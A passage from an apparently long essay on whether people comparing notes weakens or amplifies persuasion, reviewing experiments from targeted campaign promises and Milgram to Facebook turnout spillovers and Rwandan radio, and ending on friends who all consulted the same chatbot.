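Spreading a message from friend to friend can also work better than announcing it publicly if the firm dislikes risk. A public message persuades either all the sceptics or none of them, whereas one passed between friends can reach some and miss others. Those it misses can't tell whether the firm kept quiet or the news never reached them, so they don't treat silence as a bad sign. Silence is more revealing in a small office. If Priya knows that Dana spent twenty minutes with Tom, and Tom has nothing to say in favour of the move, she can guess that the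 conversation didn't persuade him.

In a 2020 model by Egorov and Sonin, as Kerman and colleagues describe it, receivers must either pay a cost to hear from the sender directly or rely on their neighbours. People with talkative friends have less reason to pay, so talk could shrink the persuader's direct audience. Galperti and Perego, at the opposite extreme from Zhang, assume that people pass everything they learn along every connection. If the nine clients at the round table did this, each report would reach all of them, and the company would be left with its public figure of 2/3. Under such complete sharing, people can hold different information only if some of them never talk, or if news flows one way, as it may between staff and managers.

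### What happens when a tailored promise leaks

In all of these models, a client who discovers a "bad" report learns the truth about the software and takes no offence. Voters may be less forgiving, and the best evidence comes from an experiment on political promises.

In *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (2011), Hersh and Schaffner told 2,500 Americans about a fictional candidate for Congress named Williams. They described him at random as a Democrat or a Republican, and said he had promised to work hard for the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100. The middle-class promise served as the baseline, since most Americans consider themselves middle class.

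The narrower promises mostly failed even with the people they were meant for. Union members and Latinos did not rate Williams detectably higher when he promised to work for them than when he promised to work for the middle class. People outside the chosen group rated him 18 to 36 points lower, depending on the group and his party. The one clear success was the Republican Williams's promise to religious conservatives, which raised his rating among born-again Christians by about 23 points and lowered it among everyone else by about 30.

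In that case, whether the promise helps Williams depends on how many other voters hear about it. Born-again Christians made up 32% of the sample, so among 100 voters the promise gains him 32 × 23 = 736 points if nobody else hears of it. He loses 30 points for each of the other 68 voters who does. He stays ahead until about 24 of them have found out, and if all of them do, he ends up 13 points worse off per voter than if he had stuck to the middle class. This assumes that a promise heard from a friend does as much damage as one read in a survey, which nobody tested. *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner 2013), the published version of the research, likewise concludes that the penalty from "mistargeted" voters is large enough to wipe out the gains from targeting.

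These voters reacted to a single sentence about a fictional candidate, and about a third of them answered "not sure" and were left out of the analysis. More importantly, each of them saw only one promise. The experiment measured how voters react to an appeal meant for another group, and nobody caught Williams promising opposite things to two groups, as Dana did. A contradiction would probably hurt a candidate more, because it also reveals dishonesty, but Hersh and Schaffner didn't test one.

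Campaigns seem to expect a penalty when divisive messages reach voters they weren't meant for. Hersh and Schaffner cite research by Hillygus and Shields, who found that American candidates raised divisive social issues more often in targeted media than in television advertisements. Targeted messages can also be hard for outsiders to discover. According to noyb, a European privacy group, every party in the German parliament used Facebook to aim personalised promises at selected voters during the 2021 election, and Facebook keeps the details of the targeting secret. Research by a television programme, *ZDF Magazin Royale*, exposed the practice.

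A persuader who does expect people to talk can stop tailoring the message, which would have made the AIs in the AISI study only slightly less persuasive. The persuader can also be vague. In survey experiments with a nationally representative sample of American adults, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) found that candidates who took imprecise positions did not, on average, put voters off, and may even have attracted some. Dana could have told everybody that the move would bring "more flexibility about where you work". Priya would have taken this to mean more days at home and Tom would have taken it to mean more company, and they could have repeated Dana's exact words to each other over lunch without finding a contradiction.

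## When does discussion weaken a persuasive message?

Kerman and colleagues' nine clients shared their reports with one another but did not discuss them. People who compare notes over lunch also argue, which may undo some of the persuader's effect. The closest experimental test of this is more than twenty years old and concerns a bill on political donations.

### Two articles about campaign money

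In early 2001 the US Senate was about to debate the McCain-Feingold bill, which would ban unlimited "soft money" donations to political parties. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, recruited 261 people at a large public university, mostly students, and gave most of them one of two articles designed to look like pages from the *New York Times* website. Both articles explained that supporters of the bill wanted to curb special interests and that opponents feared for free speech. They differed in the headline and in a quotation from a law professor, which gave priority to free speech in one article and to special interests in the other. Political scientists call this framing, which means stressing some relevant considerations so that the audience gives them more weight. Neither article misdescribed the bill, so readers who compared them would not have found a false claim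 about it.

Some readers filled in a questionnaire straight away. Others first talked in groups, usually of four, where each person had a turn to speak and then the group had up to six minutes of open discussion. In half of the discussion conditions, everyone in the group had read the same article. In the other half, two members had read each article. With two articles, these three arrangements made six conditions, and in a seventh, people read nothing and had no discussion. The table shows average support for the bill on a seven-point scale.

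| | Free-speech article | Special-interests article | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No discussion | 4.53 | 5.28 | 0.75 |
| Discussion, same article | 4.57 | 5.24 | 0.67 |
| Discussion, mixed articles | 4.66 | 4.81 | 0.15 |

Discussion among people who had read the same article barely changed its effect. In the formula d × z + s × p, the private effect d was 0.75, everyone in the conversation had encountered the same persuader (p = 1), and talk changed the effect by s = −0.08. Druckman and Nelson had expected discussion in these groups to strengthen the effect. They suspect that the occasional member whom the article hadn't persuaded was enough to prevent this. In the mixed groups, the effect fell to 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero, and average support was close to the 4.52 among people who had read nothing. They conclude that conversation limits the influence of politicians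 and the media, but only if it brings in conflicting perspectives.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the wording suggests. Only 64 people took part in mixed discussions, in about sixteen conversations. Based on the averages and spreads Druckman and Nelson report, the gap between 0.75 and 0.15 is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. They report no test of that gap. They tested whether the effect in the mixed groups differed from zero, and a real effect is more likely to fail that test when there are few groups.

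The mixed groups also brought together people who had heard different persuaders, as if Dana's ten colleagues had eaten lunch with ten people whom the old building's landlord had lobbied that morning. If everyone settled on a view halfway between the two, the effects would cancel without anybody spotting a weakness in either case. Druckman and Nelson decline to say that opinions were better after a mixed discussion.

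Ten days later, the researchers surveyed the readers who had not talked and those who had talked with people given the same article, but not those in the mixed groups. About half replied. The difference between readers of the two articles had shrunk to 0.41 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero, although the main local newspapers had not mentioned the subject since. Talking with people who had read the same article did not seem to make the effect last.

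If the result does hold, discussion may often fail to protect people outside the experiment. Druckman and Nelson cite research showing that people talk politics mostly with those who share their views. And when a persuader reaches nearly everybody with one message, almost every conversation among the targets resembles those in the same-article groups, where discussion gave no protection.

### Catching a lie

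Unlike a slanted article, a false statement gives people who discuss it something to expose. Klein and Epley (2015) asked people to watch videos and decide whether the speaker was lying, either alone or in groups of three. Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports that in the first experiment, groups were right 61.7% of the time and individuals 53.6%, where guessing would be right about half the time. Nearly all of the advantage came from the lies, which groups spotted 63.9% of the time and individuals 51.2%. When Klein and Epley combined the answers of three people who had never spoken to one another, the result was right 54% of the time, hardly better than a single person, so the groups' advantage seems to have come from discussion.

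Earlier results were similar. Frank, Paolantonio, Feeley and Servoss (2004) showed volunteers videotapes of ten students giving their opinions on the death penalty or on smoking in public. Some of the students lied. Groups of six judged the lies more accurately than individuals did, but were no more accurate about the truths. Group members also became more confident in their ability.

However, this advantage is not reliable. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, cite two studies that did not find it, one with pairs and one with groups of three to six. In their own experiment, participants judged written accounts of holidays, half of them invented, then read the opinions and reasons of between one and thirteen other people. Overall accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 66.6%, and reading thirteen opinions was not detectably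 better than reading one. The improvement was not clearly smaller among people who saw only a summary of the story instead of someone else's opinion. Reading other people's reasons is a limited form of comparing notes because nobody can ask questions, which may be why it helped so little.

Discussion also seems to help people judge false news. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, had 111 students rate four news items for truth, then rate them again after either discussing them in threes for six minutes or writing down their own reasoning. On a six-point scale, accuracy on the false items rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion. After solitary reflection it rose only from 3.88 to 4.08, which could be chance. Students who had discussed a false item first then did better on a second one alone. But there were only two false items, and ratings of the true ones became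 slightly less accurate, though this could also be chance. Some of the gain could come from general suspicion, which would hurt honest persuaders too.

If groups get better at spotting lies without getting worse at recognising truths, comparing notes hurts a manipulator more than it hurts someone with an honest case. But the researchers told all the volunteers in these experiments to decide what was true. Dana's colleagues would be talking about the building, and they might spend the whole lunch on desks and parking without asking whether the rent figure was right.

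### Refusing an order

The most dramatic effects of peers come from experiments on authority. Milgram (1963) told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks in what he called a learning experiment, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combines the counts from all 23 versions he ran. In the version used as the baseline, the volunteer worked alone and heard the victim cry out from another room. There, 25 of 40 people went all the way to 450 volts.

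Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, added two more "teachers", both actors, who defied the experimenter while he urged the volunteer to carry on. Only 4 of 40 volunteers (10%) then reached 450 volts, down from 62.5% in the baseline. When the two actors pressed the volunteer to obey instead, 29 of 40 did, only four more than in the baseline. In their statistical analysis, Haslam and colleagues found that peer pressure to disobey was one of eight features that reliably changed the outcome, but peer pressure to obey was not. Peers could still make compliance easier by giving the shocks themselves. When an actor did this and the volunteer only read out the questions, 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end.

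Milgram's defiant actors set an example, which isn't quite the same as discussion. Gamson, Fireman and Rytina studied something closer to discussion in *Encounters with Unjust Authority* (1982). They hired groups of strangers, supposedly for market research, to discuss on camera a petrol station manager whom an oil company had dismissed. The organiser gradually asked them to argue the company's side, whatever their own views, and to sign a statement letting the company use the tapes as it liked. He also kept leaving the room, so they could ask each other whether this was right. In 16 of the 33 groups, everybody refused to sign. The experiment shows that people who can talk often resist together, but it had no solitary participants, so it doesn't show how many would have resisted alone.

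Obedience resembles persuasion only up to a point. Milgram's experimenter offered few reasons, and the experiments measured how people acted, whatever they believed. Haslam and colleagues note that scholars still argue over whether "obedience" is the right word for it. The experiments count as persuasion in the broad sense, but at the same end of the range as Irving's threat to sulk. Tonya's friends can't remove that threat, but the pressure on Milgram's volunteers failed once they saw two people refuse, presumably because it depended partly on their not knowing that they could refuse without coming to harm.

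Peers can therefore break some kinds of pressure by showing that it's possible to refuse, which helps against a bullying salesman but is less useful against a false belief about rents. A colleague who disbelieves Dana gives the others a reason to check her figures, but they still have to find out who is right. The fall of more than fifty percentage points in Milgram's experiment is therefore not a sound estimate of how discussion affects an argument's persuasiveness.

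### What five people make of their five opinions

Groups in these experiments sometimes corrected their members and sometimes did not. *Bias in judgement* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed the wider evidence on whether groups are more biased than individuals and found no general pattern. It then analysed the question using a social decision scheme, a rule that derives a group's final view from its members' initial views. The answer depends on group size, the strength of the bias in individuals and the kind of bias, but the paper puts most weight on the rule.

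Suppose that a false claim has a 40% chance of fooling each of five people, independently of the others. The chance that it fools exactly three is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6², or 23%. Adding the chances for four (8%) and five (1%) gives a 32% chance that it fools a majority. If the claim has a 60% chance of fooling each person, the chance that it fools a majority is 68%. Suppose instead that anyone who sees through the claim can always convince the rest. The group then ends up fooled only if all five were fooled to begin with, which has a probability of 0.4⁵ (1%) in the first case and 0.6⁵ (8%) in the second.

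| How the group settles it | Group fooled if 40% would be fooled alone | Group fooled if 60% would be fooled alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The majority view prevails | 32% | 68% |
| One unfooled member convinces the rest | 1% | 8% |
| One fooled member convinces the rest | 92% | 99% |

In the first row, a group whose members all adopt the majority view protects people against a weak persuader, since 32% is less than 40%. It helps a strong one, since 68% is more than 60%. The turning point is a claim that fools exactly half of the people who hear it alone. Bigger groups exaggerate the pattern, and with 25 members the two figures become 15% and 85%. (All of this requires that people make their mistakes independently, which they may not if they got the claim from one source.)

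In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) ran an experiment on a closely related question with 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Groups of five voted on whether factual statements and politicians' claims were true, and each member earned a dollar if the majority was right. Some groups voted without talking, while others could first exchange typed messages for up to three minutes. Burdea and Woon called a statement easy if more than 60% of people had leaned toward the correct answer beforehand, and hard if fewer than 40% had.

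| Share correct | Easy, no chat | Easy, chat | Hard, no chat | Hard, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual votes | 77% | 81% | 33% | 44% |
| Group decisions | 92% | 83% | 22% | 44% |

Groups that didn't talk were right almost exactly as often as five independent voters would be. A majority of five is right 92% of the time when each voter is right 77% of the time, but only 20% of the time when each is right 33% of the time. With chat, individuals improved on the easy statements but their groups got worse, probably because members agreed more often. Without chat, 15 to 20% of group votes were unanimous, compared with 65 to 70% with chat. Five people who always vote together are no more reliable than one, so group accuracy fell to about that of a single member.

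A persuader cares about how many people end up believing the claim, and here the experiment goes against the simple idea that the majority view wins. After the vote, participants saw how the others in their group had voted and gave their beliefs again. Among those who hadn't talked, the average probability they gave to the right answer rose from 67% to 73% on easy statements but fell from 39% to 36% on hard ones, as if they were following the majority. Among those who had talked, it rose from 68% to 73% on easy statements and from 39% to 43% on hard ones. Seeing other people's votes without talking slightly favoured popular errors, while conversation reduced them.

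A difference of four percentage points is limited evidence, and discussion did not always help. It raised accuracy to 100% on the false statement that Rome hosted the 1896 Olympics, but lowered it to zero on a senator's claim, which fact-checkers rated true, that ninety percent of Americans wanted stronger background checks for gun buyers. Also, nobody had tried to deceive these students, who already held their mistaken beliefs. Still, the experiment suggests that the majority rule describes people who learn only what others believe, and that an informed minority has a chance when people also hear reasons.

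A group member who is right has a better chance of convincing the others when the case is easy to demonstrate. Carbone and colleagues describe research by Trouche and colleagues on reasoning problems, in which only 5% of people changed their minds after explaining their answers, but small-group discussion often corrected the same errors. Someone with the right answer to a logic problem can show the others why it is right, but it is harder to prove that a person on video is lying. In Klein and Epley's first experiment, individuals missed 48.8% of lies. Groups of three would have missed about 48% if the majority had always won, and about 12% if one member who spotted the lie had always convinced the other two. They missed 36%, which is nearer to majority rule. The comparison is rough, because some liars fool almost everyone.

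It also isn't obvious which member of a group will best resist a persuasive message. Druckman and Nelson found that, after controlling for how readily people form opinions, the articles they used had more effect on people who knew a lot about politics than on those who knew little. People who habitually form opinions were the least affected. An opinionated member may therefore protect a group from framing better than a well-read one.

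These differences can reverse a ranking based on testing people one at a time. For example, message A might fool 60% of people in private but contain a flaw that anyone who notices it can point out. Message B might fool only 40%, but its weakness is a matter of judgement that nobody can prove. A looks 50% more dangerous than B when people are tested alone, but in groups of five, A would fool about 8% and B about 32%. To decide which model to worry about, a developer would need to know how easily listeners could refute each model's claims as well as how many people believed them.

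### What only one person knows

A member who can refute the persuader still has to speak up, and groups are bad at bringing out what only one person knows. Stasser and Titus described this problem in 1985, and psychologists now study it with a task called a hidden profile. In this task, the facts everyone has point to the wrong choice or no clear choice, and the group can find the best option only by combining facts that members hold separately.

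Part of the problem is that a fact everyone knows is more likely to come up than a fact only one person knows. Suppose each person at Dana's lunch table has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. All ten have heard the rent figure from Dana, so the chance that someone mentions it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Only one of them knows about the heating across the river, so the chance that it comes up is 30%. This gap arises even if nobody is shy or dishonest. A persuader who tells everyone the same thing gives the whole group her points, while each fact against her is still known to only one person.

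Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, ran a hidden-profile experiment with 138 groups of three. Each group chatted online about three candidates for a university post. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The facts each member saw pointed to a different candidate. Members earned a bonus only if all three chose the best candidate.

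Of the 46 groups left to themselves, 15 (32.6%) succeeded. Together, the members of each group held six private facts about the best candidate, but they mentioned an average of 1.7. Córdova and colleagues give three well-documented reasons for this sort of failure: people lose track when there are many facts to compare, quiet members don't share what they know, and groups settle on an early favourite before looking at the alternatives.

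The other 92 groups had help from a language model that did not know which candidate was best. It summarised the discussion, prompted members who had said little, and argued for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Of these groups, 52 (56.5%) succeeded, and it made no difference whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Members disclosed more private facts about the best candidate when the model wrote to the whole group (2.3 on average), but not detectably more when it wrote to them privately. Success required a unanimous vote, and groups with help were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may come from agreeing more often rather than judging better. Even so, all the groups started with the same facts, and most unaided groups failed to use them.

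A persuader who varies her story benefits from the same weakness. Dana has made Priya and Tom contradictory promises about home working, but nobody will notice unless someone compares them. Neither Priya nor Tom has any reason to think their own promise is worth mentioning. If each independently has a 30% chance of bringing it up unprompted, there is a 9% chance that both do. If hearing one promise always prompts the other person to share theirs, the chance that both promises come out is 51%, because only one person needs to bring it up. A colleague who asked everyone what Dana had promised them would raise that chance to nearly 100%.

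## When does discussion spread or strengthen a message?

Dana's total effect also depends on the twenty colleagues she never spoke to, who may hear her case second-hand. Researchers have measured such spillovers in the field, most often by checking who voted.

### One visit, two voters

People who live together tend to vote alike, but this may be because they were already similar when they chose each other, not because either influences the other. To test for influence, Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, sent canvassers to households with two registered voters. Whoever answered the door heard either an appeal to vote or an appeal to recycle, chosen at random. Nickerson then checked whether the other person in the household had voted.

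The recycling appeal is important because people who answer the door to strangers probably differ from people who leave it to somebody else. A comparison with households that nobody visited would confuse those differences with the effect of the message. Because every household in the experiment got a visit, Nickerson could compare people who answered the door across the two appeals, and do the same for people who didn't.

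The canvassers worked in Denver and Minneapolis before the congressional primaries of September 2002. According to Wikisum's *Nickerson*, a page of anonymous student notes on the paper, turnout was 9.8 percentage points higher among people who heard the voting appeal at the door than among those who heard about recycling. The difference between the two groups' housemates was 6.0 points, so about 60% of the effect passed to people the canvassers never spoke to.

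That may be too high for most messages. In *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families*, Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2017) point out that the housemate could have overheard the canvasser, which would make part of the spillover a direct effect. They sent text messages, which are hard to overhear, to young Danes before two elections. About 30% of the effect seemed to pass to other people in the household, including parents, but the direct effects were so small that they couldn't rule out a spillover of zero. They found no sign that the effect reached parents who lived elsewhere. They also cite an American experiment with letters by Sinclair and colleagues, which found a spillover within households a little over half the size of Nickerson's and none between neighbouring households.

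It's also unclear how much of this is persuasion. In a Danish survey of more than 4,000 voters, about 60% had gone to the polling station with another voter, usually a relative they lived with. A woman who has decided to vote may offer her husband a lift without trying to persuade him to vote.

### Sixty-one million Facebook users

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, nearly every adult American who opened Facebook saw a banner encouraging them to vote. It had a button for telling friends "I Voted" and showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) showed about 611,000 other users the same banner without the faces, and another 613,000 no banner. They then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

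The banner with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, and the banner without them had no measurable effect, so even the direct effect depended on showing people what their friends had done. A user was also 0.224 points more likely to vote for each close friend who got the banner with faces. Close friends were the ones a user interacted with most on the site. The average user had about ten of them, and they made up 7% of all friendships. The average user's other 139 friends made no detectable difference. Bond and colleagues estimate that the banner brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

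Jones, Bond and colleagues (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017) repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and found the same pattern with smaller numbers.

| Experiment | Direct effect on turnout (points) | Spillover (points) | Extra voters for each one moved directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nickerson, doorstep visit | 9.8 | 6.0 on the housemate | 0.6 |
| Bond and colleagues, Facebook 2010 | 0.39 | 0.224 per close friend | about 5 |
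| Jones and colleagues, Facebook 2012 | 0.24 | 0.10 per close friend | about 2 |

I'd treat the last column as rough for the two Facebook experiments, despite their size. The 2010 direct effect has a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point either way. The spillover totals also assume that every close friend who sees the banner has the same effect. About 98% of users got the banner with faces, so most users had ten close friends who had seen it, and the rest typically had nine. Bond and colleagues measured the effect of that one additional friend and multiplied it by ten.

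The 2012 experiment also tested the banner separately from ordinary news feed posts reporting that a friend had voted. Having close friends who saw the banner made users more likely to vote, but having close friends who saw the posts did not. Bond and colleagues suspect that some of the influence spread in person, which would explain why only close friends mattered.

Almost nobody argues against voting, but someone who passes on a slanted claim about energy policy may meet a listener who disagrees. In *No Need to Watch* (2018), Druckman, Levendusky and McLain had some participants watch partisan television and then talk with others who hadn't. The non-viewers' opinions moved too, and how much they moved depended on whether the discussion group contained supporters of one party or both. The researchers conclude that studies of viewers alone may have greatly underestimated the influence of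 these channels, since their audiences are fairly small. In an earlier experiment, Druckman and Nelson found that discussion barely changed an article's effect when everyone present had read it. The two results are compatible because discussion can spread a message's influence to new people without strengthening its effect on those who have already seen it.

### A simple multiplier

How much could retelling add in total? Suppose each person who is persuaded talks to k others and passes on a share s of the effect to each. (Here s is a fraction, unlike the s in the earlier formula for isolated-subject tests, which stood for a number of points.) Those k people then do the same, and so on down the chain. The total is

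direct effect × (1 + ks + (ks)² + (ks)³ + …)

When ks is below 1, each step adds less than the one before, and the sum comes to

total effect = direct effect × 1/(1 − ks)

If each person tells two others (k = 2), who each move 0.2 times as far (s = 0.2), then ks = 0.4 and the multiplier is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Dana moved ten people by 6 points each, for a total of 60 points. Each of the ten tells two colleagues, who move by 1.2 points each, and that adds 24. The next two steps add 9.6 and 3.84, and the total approaches 100.

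But if ten people each tell two others, with no overlap, the first retelling reaches all twenty of the colleagues Dana missed. The next step needs forty new listeners, and there are none unless people take the story home. The total within the office is therefore at most 84, and less if two of the ten tell the same person. Nickerson's households have the same limit. With k = 1 and s = 0.6, the formula gives a multiplier of 2.5, but a household of two has only one other person to tell, so the correct multiplier is 1.6.

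When ks is 1 or more, the formula gives no finite total, because each step is at least as big as the last. The Facebook estimates put ks at roughly 2, since in 2012 a user had about five close friends and each passed on about 0.10/0.24 of the effect. Taken literally, this means one banner would have led the whole country to vote. In practice, the spread is limited because close friends share close friends, most of them had already seen the banner, and about 74% of the users matched to voting records would have voted without it. Actions that take little effort may spread further. Bond and colleagues attributed about a million extra clicks on the "I Voted" button to close friends of close friends, compared with 559,000 to close friends.

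The multiplier is also very sensitive to s. If k is 4 instead of 2, raising s from 0.2 to 0.22 increases the multiplier from 5 to more than 8. Nobody knows s that precisely for any real message, and it probably differs between a neighbour's advice and something a chatbot wrote.

The formula's most serious omission is that influence runs only from teller to listener. Suppose that when Dana's ten targets repeat her case, each of the twenty listeners moves 1.2 points towards the building but also talks the teller back by 1 point. Retelling then adds 24 points and takes away 20, which leaves a total of 64. If the listeners pushed back a little harder, retelling would lower Dana's total. The formula also assumes that the message survives retelling intact, and that people are as persuasive about something they half believe as about something they are sure of.

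### Who sits in the middle

In a model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, people who talk influence each other. Each day, everyone in the office moves halfway from their own view to the average view of the people they talk to. They eventually agree, and each person's starting view counts toward the final view in proportion to how many people they talk to.

Suppose first that everyone in Dana's office talks to the same number of colleagues. All thirty starting views then count equally. Discussion spreads Dana's 60 points across the office until everyone has moved by 2, so the total is still 60.

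Now suppose the other 29 people in the office talk only to the manager. The manager's starting view counts 29 times as much as anyone else's and carries half the total weight. The table shows the view the office settles on in each case.

| Whom Dana moves by 6 points | Equal contacts: final shift per person (total) | Manager in the middle: final shift per person (total) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten ordinary colleagues | 2.0 (60) | 1.0 (31) |
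| The manager alone | 0.2 (6) | 3.0 (90) |
| The manager and nine colleagues | 2.0 (60) | 3.9 (118) |

When a manager is in the middle, one well-chosen conversation has more effect than ten badly chosen ones. Discussion in the same office can therefore halve Dana's influence or multiply it by fifteen, depending on who she starts with.

In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested how real groups behave in these two kinds of network. They asked 1,360 people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Some worked alone, while others belonged to groups of forty and could see the average estimate of the people they were connected to between answers.

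When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average estimate became more accurate, although the simplest DeGroot model predicts that it would stay the same. The average improved because people whose first answers were far off tended to revise them more than people who had been nearly right, which gave the more accurate estimates more influence. When one person was connected to everybody, the group moved towards that person's estimate instead, and was more likely to end up further from the truth.

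Nobody in this experiment was trying to mislead anyone, and the participants exchanged numbers without giving reasons. If the pattern carries over, a false claim should lose support in an office where everyone has equal influence, as long as the people who know better stick to their view. In an office where discussion runs through one manager, the claim could gain acceptance if the manager is fooled. Dana would also need to know which kind of office she was in.

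### Knowing that the others heard it

In the cases so far, discussion has spread a message or averaged out its effect. Discussion can also change what people do about a message they all already believe.

Suppose all thirty people in the office would like to move, and Dana asks them to sign a letter to the directors. Nobody wants to look like a troublemaker, so each will sign only if they expect at least ten others to. If Dana convinces each person privately, she may still get no signatures, because none of them knows that the others agree. If she makes the same speech at a staff meeting, where they can all see each other nodding, all thirty may sign.

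The meeting creates common knowledge. In the simplest sense, this means each person knows that the others heard the message too. In the strict sense, they also know that the others know this, and so on without end. The speech can create it without being any more convincing than the private version. A persuader who talks to people privately doesn't get this benefit until they compare notes, when she may get all of it at once.

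In 2013, UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, helped run an experiment that separates the two effects unusually well. It took place in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican village of about 2,500 people where violence against women was widespread. The organisers produced a 57-minute radio soap opera in which a loving husband gradually becomes violent, and played it from a loudspeaker on the roof of the town hall. Steep slopes kept the sound from reaching part of the village. In that part, they gave some households the programme on a CD to hear at home and hinted that it was an exclusive preview. Within earshot of the loudspeaker, they invited some households to listen together in a cafeteria and let the rest choose whether to listen to the broadcast.

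A survey of 340 villagers over the next few days found no detectable effect among those who got the CD. People invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely than CD listeners to sign a petition for a victims' support group, and 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife. Being within earshot of the loudspeaker was enough to change what people thought their neighbours would tolerate, but the evidence that it changed their own actions was weaker.

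Characters in the script said that the citizens of Quialana believed beating women was wrong. CD listeners heard the same claim as other listeners, but had no reason to think their neighbours had heard it.

The organisers didn't allow conversation in the cafeteria, and only about a quarter of the invited households came, so debate in the room can't explain the result, although people may well have talked on the way home. The main weakness is that the slopes, rather than a random draw, determined who could hear the loudspeaker. The two parts of the village looked similar in the recorded data, but they may have differed in some way that nobody recorded. The public broadcast also had the unintended effect of making people invited to listen together more pessimistic than CD listeners about whether the next generation of men would be less violent, perhaps because they had all just learned how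 common the problem was.

Paluck found a related split between private belief and public behaviour in a year-long experiment in Rwanda. Some groups listened to a radio soap opera about prejudice and reconciliation, and others to one about health. The reconciliation programme changed what listeners thought other people considered acceptable, and changed their behaviour on matters such as open dissent and cooperation, but barely changed their personal beliefs. In its summary of the research, the Communication Initiative explains that people who listened in groups learned that others knew the programme's ideas, and could see them approve. It adds that the programme's effect can't be separated from the effect of listening in a group.

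An isolated-subject test that asked these Rwandans what they personally believed would have recorded a failure. It would have missed most of what changed.

### When the audience strengthens something else

Broadcasters who want people to discuss a programme can ask them to, but an experiment in eastern Congo suggests caution. In Paluck's *Is it better not to talk?* (2010), radio stations in a random half of the broadcast regions aired a soap opera about conflict between groups, followed by a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss it and consider the other side's point of view. Stations in the remaining regions aired only the soap opera.

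After a year, people in the talk-show regions discussed these matters more. They were also more intolerant, thought more about their grievances, and were less willing to help community members they disliked. An early summary of the research, quoted by Blattman, also reported some benefit for democratic attitudes, so the talk show's effects may not have been entirely harmful.

Psychologists call the tendency of discussion to push people further in the direction they already lean group polarisation. That would explain the Congolese result. In a region with fresh memories of violence, people invited to talk about their neighbours had many grievances to share, and each one they heard confirmed their own. But the talk show also had its own content, which might have stirred up grievances even among people who listened alone and never discussed it. The experiment can't separate the effect of discussion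 from the effect of that content.

In either case, the extra talk did not help the soap opera's message. A persuader can expect discussion to help when her audience already leans her way, but she may do better without it when the audience leans the other way.

Who takes part in a discussion can matter as well as which side they already favour. *Entertaining, Informing, Discussing* describes a radio experiment in which messages about women in politics led to more donations and more requests to contact civic organisations when the listening group included women. Women were also less likely than men to react badly to discussing the subject.

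### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In Rwanda in 1994, persuasion spread beyond its audience. The station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority while the genocide was under way, but hills blocked its signal in some villages. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares places that could receive the signal with places that couldn't, and estimates that the broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part in the violence, or roughly 10% of the total.

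Some of those people lived where the station couldn't be heard. Reception in one village raised participation in militia violence in nearby villages, and these spillovers appear to have caused more militia violence than the direct effects did. In a 2012 version of the paper, Yanagizawa-Drott set out a model in which radio both changes minds and helps people act together, as the staff meeting does in Dana's office. Someone who is willing to join an attack only alongside many others learns from a public broadcast that the others have heard the same call. This can't explain the effect on villages without reception, so the influence must have reached them through people, presumably including militia members who recruited or travelled.

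The evidence depends on where people could receive RTLM, which isn't the same as who listened. Many households may have had no radio, and those that did may have preferred another station. People outside the signal's range could have heard the broadcasts while visiting friends or at a roadblock. Without detailed knowledge of Rwandans' listening habits, it's hard to be confident that reception is a good stand-in for listening, and the spillover estimate relies on it as much as the direct estimate does.

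It is also unclear what the radio added to everything else that was happening. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* discusses an early draft of the research alongside the work of the political scientist Scott Straus, who argues that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider setting of violence. Comparing villages with and without a radio signal can't refute that, since all of them were in the middle of the same genocide. A man whose neighbours came to his door and told him to join them may have been persuaded, or may have feared what they would do if he refused.

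## What if the peers are fake, or everyone heard it from the same AI?

People who compare notes usually assume that each note adds evidence. Suppose Priya, Tom and a third colleague, Sam, each ask the same chatbot whether the heating works in the building across the river. Each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does. The chatbot is right about such things two times in three, and it tells all three that the heating is fine. When they meet for lunch and compare notes, each has good reason to be 67% sure.

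### Three friends and one chatbot

The chatbot is twice as likely to say the heating is fine if it works as if it doesn't, so its answer moves each friend from even odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The friends have only one answer between them, so they should still be at 2 to 1 after lunch. If Priya treats what Tom and Sam tell her as fresh evidence, she counts the chatbot's answer three times and reaches 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. That would be correct if the three matching answers had come from engineers who were each right two times in three and had never spoken to one another. If Tom and Sam make the same mistake as Priya, then when the chatbot says the heating is fine, all three will expect to be wrong one time in nine but will be wrong one time in three.

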